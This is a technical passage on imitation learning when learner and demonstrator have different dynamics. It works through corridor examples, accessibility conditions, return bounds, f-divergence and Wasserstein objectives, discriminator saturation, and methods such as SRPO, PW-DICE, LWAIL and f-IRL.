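Even when the learner can make every transition the demonstrator makes, it may be unable to match the demonstrator's state distribution. Suppose the learner in the three-square corridor can now jump from A to C, but one jump in five falls short and lands on B. The learner can then make every step the demonstrator makes. If it jumps at once, and moves on to C whenever it lands on B, its state distribution over A, B and C is (0.1, 0.018, 0.882). It cannot remove the 0.018 on B, because it can only avoid the risk of landing there by staying on A.

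| Learner | Demonstrated states reachable? | Demonstrated transitions feasible? | Demonstrated distribution reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, no jump | Yes | No | No |
| Grid, no diagonal moves | Yes | No | No |
| Ring, opposite direction, random start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corridor, unreliable jump | Yes | Yes | No |

If the learner's dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each action in a given state always has the same result, the learner can match the demonstrator's state distribution whenever it can make every transition the demonstrator makes. It can select each next state directly, so it can reproduce the demonstrator's transitions by selecting next states with the same probabilities.

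### Equal accessibility

Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) based a theory on this condition in *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*. They call two environments "homomorphous" if they differ only in dynamics and, for every pair of states s and s', either both environments have an action that leads from s to s' or neither does. The actions need not be the same. Their example is pendulums of different lengths, which can all reach the upright position, though the longer ones need more force.

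In deterministic environments of this kind, choosing an action means choosing the next state, and both agents can choose from the same next states. If the reward depends only on states, the same routes are best for both. Their best policies can differ only if reaching a given state takes one agent more effort than the other.

The main theorem of Xue and colleagues limits this effect. It uses four quantities:

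- ε_m bounds how far apart the next states can be when both agents take the same action in the same state.
- λ₁ is the most that the reward can change per unit of change in the action, with the states held fixed.
- λ₂ bounds how much an agent must change its action to correct a given difference in the next state.
- Δ, the action gap, is the smallest amount by which the best action beats any other action, over all states and all the dynamics considered.

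To reach the same next state as the other agent, an agent changes its action by at most λ₂ε_m, which changes its reward by at most λ₁λ₂ε_m. The theorem is that the two optimal policies have identical state distributions if

Δ > (2 − γ) λ₁λ₂ε_m / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the action gap must be more than 101 times the largest change in reward on a single step. The factor is large because small differences in effort can add up over many steps and make another route better.

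Xue and colleagues call the assumption mild. They argue that Δ is large in driving, where departing from the best action can be very dangerous, and that λ₁ is small in a recommendation system, where the user's experience matters much more than which item the system shows. But the condition on Δ is hard to meet when actions are continuous, as they are for most simulated robots. An action very close to the best one usually has almost the same value, so the smallest gap is zero and the theorem does not apply.

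Equal accessibility is also a strong requirement for robots. Under half gravity, a robot in mid-air falls more slowly however it moves its joints. It cannot reach the next state it would reach under full gravity, because that state includes a higher downward speed. Changing gravity, mass or limb length will often violate the requirement, even if the agents move in broadly similar ways.

The experiments in the 2023 paper therefore concern similar state distributions, not identical ones. In one, Xue and colleagues trained a policy to balance an inverted pendulum under gravity of 5 and another under gravity of 10. Both policies spent most of their time at small angles and low speeds, but their most common torques differed. The task favours similar distributions because both pendulums spend nearly the whole run close to the same balanced position.

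A second experiment used recorded data from three simulated bodies, each under several dynamics. The algorithm, SRPO, maximises the environment's reward plus a bonus for states that resemble those good policies visit. It scored 0.61 on average, where 1 is roughly expert performance. A version that compared state–action pairs scored 0.54, and the underlying method without the bonus scored 0.53. This supports the idea that states carry over between dynamics better than actions do. However, most of the advantage over the state–action version came from one body, the hopper, where SRPO scored 0.83 and the state–action version scored 0.68. On the other two bodies, the difference was 0.02 or less.

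### The lava world and the cost of detours

Two years later, Xue and colleagues argued that equal accessibility fails in many tasks. Their main example is the lava world, the grid with one fixed block of lava and one movable block that may be in any of four rows. The agent loses 0.02 per step and gains 1 at the goal. Entering lava ends the run.

State matching fails if the block moves onto the demonstrated route, because the learner can no longer follow that route or reach its state distribution. It also fails if the block moves away. The learner can then still reach the demonstrated distribution by taking the old detour, but the detour may no longer be the best route.

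Xue and colleagues also give an example from a driving simulator. A good driver can go fast in light traffic. In dense traffic, fast driving leads to collisions, so they describe safe driving at high speed as inaccessible. In terms of the three questions above, the car may still be able to reach a high speed briefly, but it cannot reach a state distribution in which it drives fast most of the time.

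To cover such cases, they replaced equal accessibility with a weaker condition that allows detours. Suppose the first environment allows a direct step from s to s'. The second environment is "M-R_s accessible" from the first if, for every such step, it allows some path from s to s' of N steps, where N is at most M, and

| Σ γⁿ⁻¹ r(sₙ, aₙ, sₙ₊₁) + (1 − γᴺ⁻¹) V*(s) | ≤ R_s

The sum, from n = 1 to N − 1, is the reward collected on the extra steps of the path, those after the first. The other term is the value lost by arriving late, where V*(s) is the best return obtainable from s in the first environment. Both are zero if N = 1, so equal accessibility is the special case in which M = 1 and R_s = 0 in both directions. The three-square corridor needs M = 2 because the learner takes two steps to replace the demonstrator's jump.

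The condition relaxes the requirement on transitions but not on states. If every direct step in one environment has a detour in the other, an agent can replace a whole route step by step, so every state it can reach in the first environment is also reachable in the second. This is a problem for the lava world, where the state includes an indicator of whether lava is within one step. The state that combines a given square with an indicator of zero is reachable when the lava is elsewhere, but no detour leads to it when the lava is next to that square.

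Xue and colleagues nevertheless classify the lava world as 3-0.03 accessible, presumably considering only the agent's movements. Even then, 0.03 looks too low, since the penalties for two extra steps alone total 0.04. The cause seems to be the plus sign in the formula. The loss from a detour should be the value lost through delay minus the reward collected on the way. When the extra steps are penalized, the two losses should add up, but in the formula they partly cancel.

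### What the return bound guarantees

From this condition, Xue and colleagues derived a limit on how much return a policy can lose. In their preprint, the return of a policy whose state distribution is close to the reference is at least the best return in any of the environments minus

(2R_s + 6λ + 2R_max ε) / (1 − γ)

Here R_s is the detour cost just defined, λ is the same as λ₁ above (the sensitivity of the reward to the action), and R_max is the largest absolute reward on a single step. The reference is an optimal policy's state distribution in one of the environments, restricted to states reachable in all of them. ε is the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence between this reference and the policy's own state distribution in any environment.

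Suppose that γ = 0.99, R_s = 0.03, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.05. The highest possible return is R_max / (1 − γ) = 100, and the possible loss is:

| Part of the loss | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detours, 2R_s / (1 − γ) | 6 | 6 |
| Actions, 6λ / (1 − γ) | 0 | 60 |
| Mismatch, 2R_max ε / (1 − γ) | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 76 |

If the best return is close to 100, the first column guarantees a return of about 84 and the second only about 24. Actions matter this much because the bound allows for the worst possible difference between the two agents' actions at every step.

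Xue and colleagues list λ and R_max for common test environments and conclude that λ will not dominate the bound. This is true for the hopper, where λ is 0.001 and R_max is 3.8, but for the ant, where λ is 0.5 and R_max is 6, the action term alone allows a loss of 300 out of a maximum of 600.

The bound on the loss grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ), whereas several earlier bounds grow with the square of that factor. This is an improvement, but the highest possible return also grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ). As a share of that maximum, the bound is (2R_s + 6λ) / R_max + 2ε. If rewards are never negative, the bound is informative only when this share is below 1.

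The mismatch term appears to be too small. The average rewards of two policies can differ by up to 2R_max times the total variation distance between their state distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share of time they spend in each state. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can be much smaller than that distance. For example, suppose the best policy spends 60 per cent of its time in a state with reward 1 and the rest in a state with reward −1, while another policy divides its time equally between the two. Their average rewards differ by 0.2, but the divergence is about 0.005, so the mismatch term 2R_max ε is only 0.01.

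A valid version of the term is 2R_max √(2ε). The 2023 paper's bound, which uses a KL divergence, does contain a square root. With this correction, the mismatch part of the table rises from 10 to 63, and the totals become 69 and 129. The total of 69 still guarantees something if the best return is close to 100, but 129 exceeds the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing when rewards are never negative.

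The bound can also be uninformative when the two agents' distributions are very similar. In the lava world, no return exceeds 1. With R_s = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, the detour term alone allows a loss of 6, which is more than the difference between the best and worst possible behaviour. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak when R_s is large, as when a detour crosses a square with a reward of −100, but in this example it is uninformative even though R_s is small.

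The three-square corridor shows why the bound is loose. With a reward of 1 for each step on C, the learner's best return is 0.9 below the demonstrator's. The definition also gives R_s = (1 − 0.9) × 9 = 0.9, so R_s correctly measures the loss from the missing jump. But the bound multiplies R_s by 2 / (1 − γ) = 20, which allows a loss of 18 even though the highest possible return is 10. Multiplying by this factor would make sense if the learner had to make a new detour at every step, but this learner makes only one.

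## Measures of mismatch when no exact match exists

Forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance all measure the gap between two state distributions. Each is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so if an exact match is possible, the same policies minimise all four. If it is impossible, different policies can minimise different measures, and one measure can be smallest for a learner that never moves.

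### Measures based on probability ratios

An f-divergence compares the two agents' shares of time state by state. Let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0, and let u(s) = ρᴱ(s) / ρᴸ(s). Then

D_f(ρᴱ‖ρᴸ) = Σ ρᴸ(s) f(u(s))

A state that only the demonstrator visits contributes the limit of its term as ρᴸ(s) shrinks to zero. Different choices of f give the two KL divergences and Jensen–Shannon, where m is the average of the two distributions:

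| Measure | f(u) | Written out | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | Σ ρᴱ log(ρᴱ/ρᴸ) | Infinite |
| Reverse KL | −log u | Σ ρᴸ log(ρᴸ/ρᴱ) | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2)] | ½ KL(ρᴱ‖m) + ½ KL(ρᴸ‖m) | log 2, about 0.69 |

Ni and colleagues, whose f-IRL works with any of the three, leave out the ½ in the last row, which only doubles the value.

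Forward KL is infinite if the demonstrator visits any state that the learner never visits, and reverse KL is infinite if the learner visits any state that the demonstrator never visits. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite in both cases because it compares each agent's state distribution with m, the average of the two, which covers every state that either agent visits.

An algorithm usually has samples from the two distributions and not their probabilities, so it can't compute these sums directly. It can use an equivalent dual form instead:

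D_f(ρᴱ‖ρᴸ) = max over T: 𝔼ᴱ[T(s)] − 𝔼ᴸ[f*(T(s))], where f*(t) = max over u of (ut − f(u))

T can be any function of the state, so a neural network can represent it, and both averages need only samples. For Jensen–Shannon, the dual form becomes the familiar discriminator objective:

JS = log 2 + ½ max over D: { 𝔼ᴱ[log D(s)] + 𝔼ᴸ[log(1 − D(s))] }

The same discriminator can serve several divergences, depending on how the algorithm turns D into a reward. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) list the first two rows below. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved the third for image generators:

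| Reward | What the learner minimises |
|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Reverse KL |
| log D | Reverse KL minus twice Jensen–Shannon |

Arjovsky and Bottou regard the minus sign in the last row as a fault, since that term pushes the two distributions apart.

These correspondences assume an optimal discriminator and runs of equal length. The second assumption often fails for walking robots, because a run ends when the robot falls. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so a learner can collect more reward just by staying upright, while log D is always negative and favours short runs. Orsini and colleagues found that −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on such tasks, but that the advantage disappeared once they corrected for run length.

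### The Wasserstein distance

The 1-Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart states are as well as on their probabilities. It starts from a ground distance c(x,y) between single states. A transport plan Π(x,y) specifies how much probability to move from x to y, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(ρᴸ, ρᴱ) = min over Π: Σ Π(x,y) c(x,y)

The plan must be non-negative, take exactly ρᴸ(x) from each state x and deliver exactly ρᴱ(y) to each state y. This is the primal form. The dual form, due to Kantorovich and Rubinstein, replaces the plan with a function w(s), which papers call a critic:

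W(ρᴸ, ρᴱ) = max over w: 𝔼ᴱ[w(s)] − 𝔼ᴸ[w(s)], subject to |w(x) − w(y)| ≤ c(x,y) for all x and y

A learner can use w(s) as its reward. Unlike the output of an unrestricted discriminator, w can't change abruptly between neighbouring states.

### The corridor under each measure

In the three-square corridor, the demonstrator jumps from A to C and has shares (0.1, 0, 0.9) on A, B and C, while the learner has to pass through B. With γ = 0.9, natural logarithms and neighbouring squares one unit apart, three of the learner's policies score as follows:

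| Learner's policy | Shares on A, B, C | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to C as fast as possible | 0.1, 0.09, 0.81 | 0.095 | Infinite | 0.032 | 0.09 |
| Go to B and wait | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Stay on A | 1, 0, 0 | Infinite | 2.30 | 0.53 | 1.80 |

Forward KL is lowest for the fastest policy, where it equals 0.9 × log(0.9/0.81). The Wasserstein distance is also lowest there, because the optimal transport plan only moves the 0.09 of probability mass on B one square to the right. Jensen–Shannon divergence is lowest for a nearly identical policy, which spends 10.4 per cent of its time on A instead of 10 per cent.

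Minimising reverse KL has the opposite effect and keeps the learner on A. The learner can't reach C without spending some time on B, which the demonstrator never visits, so every policy that ever leaves A has an infinite reverse KL. Staying on A gives log(1/0.1) = 2.30, which is the only finite value and therefore the minimum.

In practice, a network's estimate of the demonstrator's share on B is unlikely to be exactly zero, and even a small positive estimate changes the result. If the estimate mixes 1 per cent of uniform noise into the demonstrator's distribution, the reverse KL is 0.21 for the fastest policy and 2.28 for staying on A. The best policy then leaves A only slightly later than the fastest policy does, and spends 13 per cent of its time there. If the estimated share on B is one in a million, the best policy spends 24 per cent of its time on A. The learner therefore stays on A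 longer as the estimate improves.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinite values but doesn't account for the distance between states. It ranks staying on A above waiting on B because the demonstrator visits A but not B. The Wasserstein distance reverses this order because B is closer to C than A is.

The rewards differ in the same way. When the learner follows the fastest policy, the optimal discriminator is 0.5 on A, 0 on B and 0.53 on C, so the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69, 0 and 0.75. If the learner trained to convergence on this fixed reward, it would stay on A, because staying returns 6.93 and going to C returns 6.75. The reward is a guide only to small changes from the current policy, so the discriminator has to keep training alongside the policy. An optimal Wasserstein critic for the corridor is w = 0 on A, 1 on B and 2 on C. It stays optimal whatever the learner does, and a learner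 trained on it from scratch would go straight to C.

### When the learner cannot reach the main state

Now suppose the demonstrator walks through B and has shares (0.1, 0.09, 0.81), but a barrier keeps the learner out of C. The learner can then choose only how to divide its time between A and B, with at least 0.1 on A.

| Learner's policy | Shares on A, B, C | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
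|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave A with probability 0.1 per step, then wait on B | 0.53, 0.47, 0 | Infinite | 1.66 | 0.43 | 1.24 |
| Go to B and wait | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | Infinite | 2.07 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Stay on A | 1, 0, 0 | Infinite | 2.30 | 0.53 | 1.71 |

Forward KL is infinite for every policy, so it doesn't rank them. Reverse KL is lowest when the learner keeps the demonstrator's 10-to-9 ratio of A to B and scales both shares up to sum to 1. The same shares minimize Jensen–Shannon divergence, and they also minimize forward KL if we leave out the infinite term, which is the same for every policy.

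This is an odd way to imitate the demonstrator, which passed through A and B only to reach C. The learner copies how the demonstrator divided its time between A and B, and spends more than half of its own time at the start. The Wasserstein distance is instead lowest for a learner that goes straight to B and waits there, next to C.

The Wasserstein distance is smaller when the robot waits at B, beside C, than when it waits at A, so someone has to judge whether being closer to C helps with the task. A robot that has to deliver a parcel to C can at least leave it nearby. If C is a charging pad, the robot gets no more charge at B than at A.

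### When the discriminator becomes too accurate

In both corridors, the two agents share at least one square. Robots with continuous positions and velocities may never visit exactly the same state, and a discriminator can then separate their states completely even when the differences are small.

Arjovsky and Bottou analysed this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), on which GAIL is modelled. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They proved that if the two sets of images don't overlap, some smooth discriminator separates them perfectly and is constant around every real and generated image. The same holds, apart from a negligible set of points, if the sets are thin surfaces that cross without lining up. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum of log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, however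 close together the surfaces are.

They also tested this by freezing a partly trained generator and training a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, and within 4,000 updates the generator's training signal had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. This happened even when the generated images were already very good.

In imitation learning, the policy receives only the discriminator's value in the states the learner visits, not its slope, but the effect is similar. If D is close to 0 in all of those states, so is −log(1 − D), and different policies get about the same reward. The log-ratio reward is strongly negative in all of them, and its differences between states may depend more on how the network happened to train than on closeness to the demonstrator. The same happens with transitions on the diagonal grid of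 Gangwani and colleagues.

Saturation can be temporary when both agents have the same dynamics, because a learner that keeps improving will eventually visit some of the same states as the demonstrator, but it can be permanent when their dynamics differ. Under half gravity, for instance, a robot's mid-air speeds may distinguish it from the demonstrator no matter how well it jumps.

The first corridor has a mild version of the problem. While the learner stays on A, the optimal discriminator is 0.09 on A and 1 on C, and it can take any value on B because neither agent goes there. Once the learner tries B, the optimal value there is 0, so the first step towards C lowers the reward. The learner discovers the high reward at C only if it happens to take a second step. The Wasserstein critic doesn't create this dip because its value rises by 1 at each square.

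### Limiting the discriminator

One remedy is to add random noise to the discriminator's inputs, which spreads out both distributions until they overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the noise has mean zero and total variance V, and the noisy states lie within a ball of diameter K, then

W(ρᴸ, ρᴱ) ≤ 2√V + 2K √JS(noisy ρᴸ, noisy ρᴱ)

A learner that reduces the noisy Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore also reduces an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, though never below 2√V.

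The right amount of noise depends on the gap between the states. If two states are one unit apart and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each, the best possible discriminator identifies the source correctly 69 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of one sixth, it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, so the noise hardly helps. Too much noise hides differences that the learner could have corrected.

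*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) adjusts the noise automatically. An encoder turns each state s into a random code z, and the discriminator sees only the code. The average of KL(E(z|s)‖r(z)) must stay below a budget, where E(z|s) is the distribution of codes for state s and r(z) is a standard Gaussian. A penalty weight rises when the average exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. The budget caps how much information the code can carry about the state. Separating two equally common classes without error takes one bit, so a budget below one bit rules out perfect accuracy.

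Two other remedies limit how steep the discriminator can be. A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss that discourages steep slopes. Spectral normalisation rescales each of the network's weight matrices so that none can increase the length of its input vector.

Peng and colleagues compared several of these remedies on five movements, from running to a backflip. The demonstrators were human actors, the learner was a simulated humanoid, and the discriminator saw only states. Averaged over the five movements, the errors in the joint angles were:

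| Training signal | Average error (radians) |
|---|---|
| Plain discriminator | 0.83 |
| Noise on the inputs | 0.69 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 |
| Bottleneck | 0.33 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.27 |
| Reward written by hand | 0.20 |

This evidence is useful here because a simulated body probably can't reproduce a human movement exactly. Fixed noise was unreliable and made the cartwheel and the run slightly worse. However, each method had only three training runs per movement. There were also no demonstrations from the same simulated body, so the effect of different dynamics can't be separated from the difficulty of the movements.

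Orsini and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, training more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Spectral normalisation worked best overall, closely followed by gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay. The last two are standard ways of preventing overfitting and are not specific to adversarial training. On the four easiest tasks, the learner did very well without any of these remedies. When none was used, the best learning rate for the discriminator was more than a hundred times below the policy's, which suggests that slow training also keeps the discriminator from becoming too accurate.

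An exact match was possible in most of these tasks, except two with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. People had stopped whenever they considered the job done, while the learner's runs always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may have been unable to match their distribution of states. Limits on the discriminator helped more with the human demonstrations than with artificial ones. The best reward also changed, from the log-ratio with artificial demonstrations to −log(1 − D) with human ones, which corresponds to the bounded Jensen–Shannon divergence.

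Orsini and colleagues suspect the reason was boundedness, which keeps the penalty for any unmatched state finite. That would fit the corridor, where reverse KL fails but Jensen–Shannon doesn't. But two tasks are limited evidence, and people also differ from artificial demonstrators in other ways. For example, they pause to think and may choose different actions in the same state.

Gu and colleagues tested rewards against target distributions that they had specified by hand, which a body may also be unable to produce. They used the energy distance to judge the results:

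2𝔼‖x − y‖ − 𝔼‖x − x'‖ − 𝔼‖y − y'‖

Here x and x' are independent samples from the learner, and y and y' are samples from the target. The reward log D came closer to the target on HalfCheetah and the ant, and the log-ratio came closer on a humanoid. These results are weak support for any general rule about which divergence to choose.

### Which states count as close

All of these remedies make the comparison depend on distance again. A discriminator with limited slopes must give similar values to nearby states, and Arjovsky and Bottou point out that the shape of the added noise determines which states count as near. The Wasserstein distance makes this choice explicit through the ground distance c. Most methods use the Euclidean distance between state vectors.

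*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* illustrates the main objection to straight-line distance with a state that is close to the demonstrator's but from which the learner can't reach it. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger on the other side of a wall. A spot against the wall is 1 metre from the charger in a straight line but 20 metres by the shortest route. The doorway is 5 metres from the charger by either measure. The spot against the wall scores better on straight-line distance, although the doorway is the better place to be.

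The harm from a poor ground distance depends on whether the learner can reach the charger. If the learner can match the demonstrator's visited states exactly, doing so gives a Wasserstein distance of zero under any ground distance. A poor choice can then slow training or trap the learner at the wall, but it doesn't change the best policy. If the learner is too wide for the doorway, the ground distance determines which policy is best, and with a poor choice even perfect training would leave the learner at the wall.

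The distance also depends on the units chosen for each part of the state. A robot's state mixes positions, angles and speeds, and measuring speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second would make speed dominate the distance. An f-divergence avoids this problem because rescaling the states doesn't change the probability ratios.

The dual form allows any ground distance, but in practice it makes a better one harder to choose. Implementations usually limit the critic's slope with a gradient penalty, which measures that slope in Euclidean terms.

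Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, avoid the restriction by working with the primal form. Their method, PW-DICE, combines the transport plan with the flow equations that define the learner's reachable distributions:

min over Π and ρ: Σ Π(x,y) c(x,y), subject to
- Σ_y Π(x,y) = Σₐ ρ(x,a) for every state x
- Σ_x Π(x,y) = ρᴱ(y) for every state y
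- the flow equations for ρ(s,a) under the learner's dynamics

In a small environment, this problem is a linear program. Its solution gives the reachable distribution closest to the demonstrator's and a policy that produces it. For continuous states, PW-DICE adds two KL penalties to make the problem tractable. It then trains the policy on recorded actions from the learner's environment, giving more weight to those the solution favours.

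PW-DICE also learns its ground distance. It trains an embedding g(s), a vector for each state, so that consecutive states in the recorded data end up close together. The cost is

c(x,y) = −R(x) + β ‖g(x) − g(y)‖²

where R(x) is roughly the log of how much more often the demonstrator visits x than the recorded data do, and β is a weight. Yan and colleagues print R with a plus sign, but it must be negative for frequently demonstrated states to be cheap, as it is when they compare their method with SMODICE, an older one based on f-divergences.

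The PW-DICE experiments only partly support the idea. In random environments with 20 states, PW-DICE came closer to the demonstrator's return than SMODICE did. But the ground distance there was 1 between any two different states, which makes the Wasserstein distance equal to the total variation distance. Total variation is an f-divergence, so geometry can't explain the result. On simulated robots, the learned distance and a simple measure of the angle between state vectors both worked well when combined with R. None of the distances, including the learned one, worked on its own.

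PW-DICE also did better than SMODICE when Yan and colleagues scrambled the state variables with a random matrix. Invertible scrambling doesn't change exact f-divergences, so SMODICE's difficulties probably came from its neural networks.

LWAIL, the method in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, keeps the dual form and changes the space in which the critic works. Before imitation begins, it trains a function on a small set of random movements:

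V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

This estimates how often, with discounting, an agent that starts in s and heads for goal z will visit s₊. The vectors φ and ψ and the matrix T are all learned. LWAIL then fixes φ and trains the critic on pairs of consecutive embedded states, φ(s) and φ(s'), so straight-line distance in the embedding replaces distance between raw states.

In a medium-sized maze, LWAIL scored 145 with the embedding and 118 without it. When random shifts moved the start away from the demonstrated one, the scores were 143 and −17. On four simulated robots, the embedding raised the average score from 74 to 99, with nearly all of the gain on the ant and the two-legged Walker2D. These results suggest that a better distance measure can matter a lot when the learner is far from the demonstration.

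Other results in the same work are less favourable. An earlier Wasserstein method, WDAIL, averaged 90 on the four robots without the embedding and 53 with it. In a maze that an ant had to cross, LWAIL scored 35 with the embedding and almost nothing without it, but SMODICE, which has no learned distance, scored 44. The embedding clearly matters to LWAIL, but it doesn't improve every method.

The main experiments with both methods also used the same dynamics for demonstrator and learner, so they mostly show how the ground distance affects training when a match is possible. They provide less evidence about whether it leads to a sensible compromise when no match exists.

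Learned distances have another weakness when the dynamics differ. A straight-line distance between embeddings is the same in both directions, but reachability often isn't. For example, a robot may be able to drop off a ledge but not climb back up. The primal form could handle this, since its cost doesn't have to be symmetric.

The second weakness is harder to fix. Both methods learn their embeddings from movements in the learner's environment, which never include states the learner can't reach. In the corridor with the barrier, C would never appear in those data, so its position in the embedding would be a guess. Adding the demonstrator's movements would place C next to B, because the demonstrator steps from one to the other, even though the barrier prevents the learner from taking that step.

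## f-IRL: a reward from the gradient of a divergence

A divergence between two state distributions scores a policy, but it is not a reward that another agent can train on. f-IRL, the method of Ni and colleagues, uses the divergence to learn such a reward. It calculates how the divergence would change if each state's reward rose slightly, then shifts all the rewards in the direction that makes the divergence smaller. The method belongs to setting A, in which reward learning takes place in the demonstrator's own dynamics.

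### The training loop

f-IRL accepts either states recorded from a demonstrator or a density ρᴱ(s) that a designer has written down. Its reward r_θ(s) is a neural network with parameters θ. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises the total reward plus α times the policy's entropy, and collect its trajectories. A larger α makes the policy more random.
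2. Estimate the ratio u(s) = ρᴱ(s) / ρ_θ(s), where ρ_θ is the state distribution of this policy. With recorded states, a discriminator D supplies the ratio as D / (1 − D). With a specified density, f-IRL fits a density model to the learner's states and divides.
3. Use the ratios to calculate the gradient of the divergence with respect to θ, and move θ a small step against it.

f-IRL outputs the final reward network and policy. It uses the same discriminator as state-only GAIL, but only to measure the ratio, and nothing depends on the discriminator after training.

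In theory, step 1 should find the best policy for the current reward. Training a policy from scratch each time would be slow, so Ni and colleagues continue from the previous policy and run only ten episodes of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, before each reward update.

### Deriving the gradient

Ni and colleagues use runs of a fixed length T with no discounting, and leave out the starting state because the policy can't control it. They assume that the probability of a run τ is

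ρ_θ(τ) = p(τ) exp(Σₜ r_θ(sₜ) / α) / Z

where p(τ) is the product of the start probability and all the transition probabilities, and Z makes the total equal 1.

Let η(s) be the number of times a run visits state s, so that ρ_θ(s) is the average of η(s) divided by T. If the reward of some state x rises slightly, runs that visit x more often than average become more likely. The state distribution then changes at the rate

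∂ρ_θ(s) / ∂r(x) = cov(η(s), η(x)) / (αT)

The covariance is positive if runs that visit x often also tend to visit s often.

The other ingredient is the effect of ρ_θ(s) on the divergence. Differentiating ρ_θ(s) f(u(s)) with respect to ρ_θ(s) gives f(u) − u f'(u), which Ni and colleagues call h_f(u). Multiplying the two rates and summing over s gives

∂D_f / ∂r(x) = cov( Σₜ h_f(u(sₜ)), η(x) ) / (αT)

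For a reward network, Σₜ ∇_θ r_θ(sₜ) takes the place of η(x). This is their Theorem 4.1. The three usual divergences differ only in h_f:

| Divergence | h_f(u) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | −u |
| Reverse KL | 1 − log u |
| Jensen–Shannon | −log(1 + u) |

All three functions fall as u rises, so each update favours runs through states that the demonstrator visits more than the learner. Adding a constant to h_f has no effect because every run has the same length, so with reverse KL a designer can specify a target density without scaling it to sum to 1.

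The appendix also derives a Wasserstein version that replaces h_f(u(s)) with −w(s), the negative of the critic's value. The experiments cover only the three f-divergences.

### One update by hand

Suppose that a run has a single step, which takes the agent to s₁ or s₂, and that α = 1. The demonstrator's shares are (0.8, 0.2). Both rewards start at zero, so the learner's shares are (0.5, 0.5). The ratios are then 1.6 and 0.4, and for forward KL the values of h_f are −1.6 and −0.4, with an average of −1. The gradient for the reward of s₁ is

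0.5 × (−1.6) − 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3

and the gradient for s₂ is +0.3. With a step size of 1, the rewards become 0.3 and −0.3. The learner now chooses s₁ with probability 0.65, and the forward KL falls from 0.19 to 0.06. The updates fade out as the gap between the rewards approaches log 4, or about 1.39, because the learner then prefers s₁ by 4 to 1. Reverse KL would give a first gradient of −0.35 and Jensen–Shannon −0.15.

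Maximum-entropy IRL makes the same first update as forward KL here. Its gradient is the demonstrator's expected visits minus the learner's, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for s₁. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the full derivation. The two methods differ when runs are longer. Maximum-entropy IRL minimises the forward KL between distributions over whole runs, and still changes each state's reward by the difference in visits to that state. f-IRL also accounts for the other states visited on runs through that state, so it may leave the reward of an over-visited state unchanged if that state lies on the way to an under-visited one.

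### Two methods that match states without a lasting reward

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) had already proposed f-MAX, an adversarial method for the same family of divergences. Its state-only form trains the function T from the dual form of the divergence and rewards the policy with f*(T(s)). When T is optimal, this reward equals −h_f(u(s)), which is, up to constants, the log-ratio for reverse KL and −log(1 − D) for Jensen–Shannon.

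f-MAX and f-IRL calculate the same quantity but use it differently. f-MAX uses it as the policy's reward, which becomes the same in every state once the distributions match. f-IRL uses it to update a separate reward network. When the distributions match, the covariance is zero, so the network stops changing and keeps the reward that produced the match.

Forward KL causes a problem for f-MAX that f-IRL avoids. The f-MAX reward would be u, whose average under the current policy is always 1, whether or not the policy has improved. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced it with −u log u in a variant called FAIRL. The average of this reward is minus the forward KL, but individual values can seem perverse. In the two-state example they are −0.75 for s₁ and 0.37 for s₂, so FAIRL gives more reward to s₂, which the learner already visits too often. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as making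 the learner cover the demonstrator's distribution from the outside inwards. FAIRL did about as well as the reverse-KL version on their benchmarks, which matched state–action pairs. f-IRL can use u unchanged, because a covariance depends on differences between runs and not on the average.

*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) introduces an exploration method that minimises the reverse KL divergence between the policy's state density ρ(s) and a target density p*(s). The policy's reward is log p*(s) − log ρ(s), so it depends on where the policy already goes. If the target is split evenly between two states, a policy trained to convergence on this reward goes to the state it has visited less. The other state then becomes the less visited one, and the policy can switch back and forth forever. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues fit the density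 to all past policies together. Their algorithm returns all of these policies, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each run. The resulting mixture of policies matches the target, although no single reward produces it.

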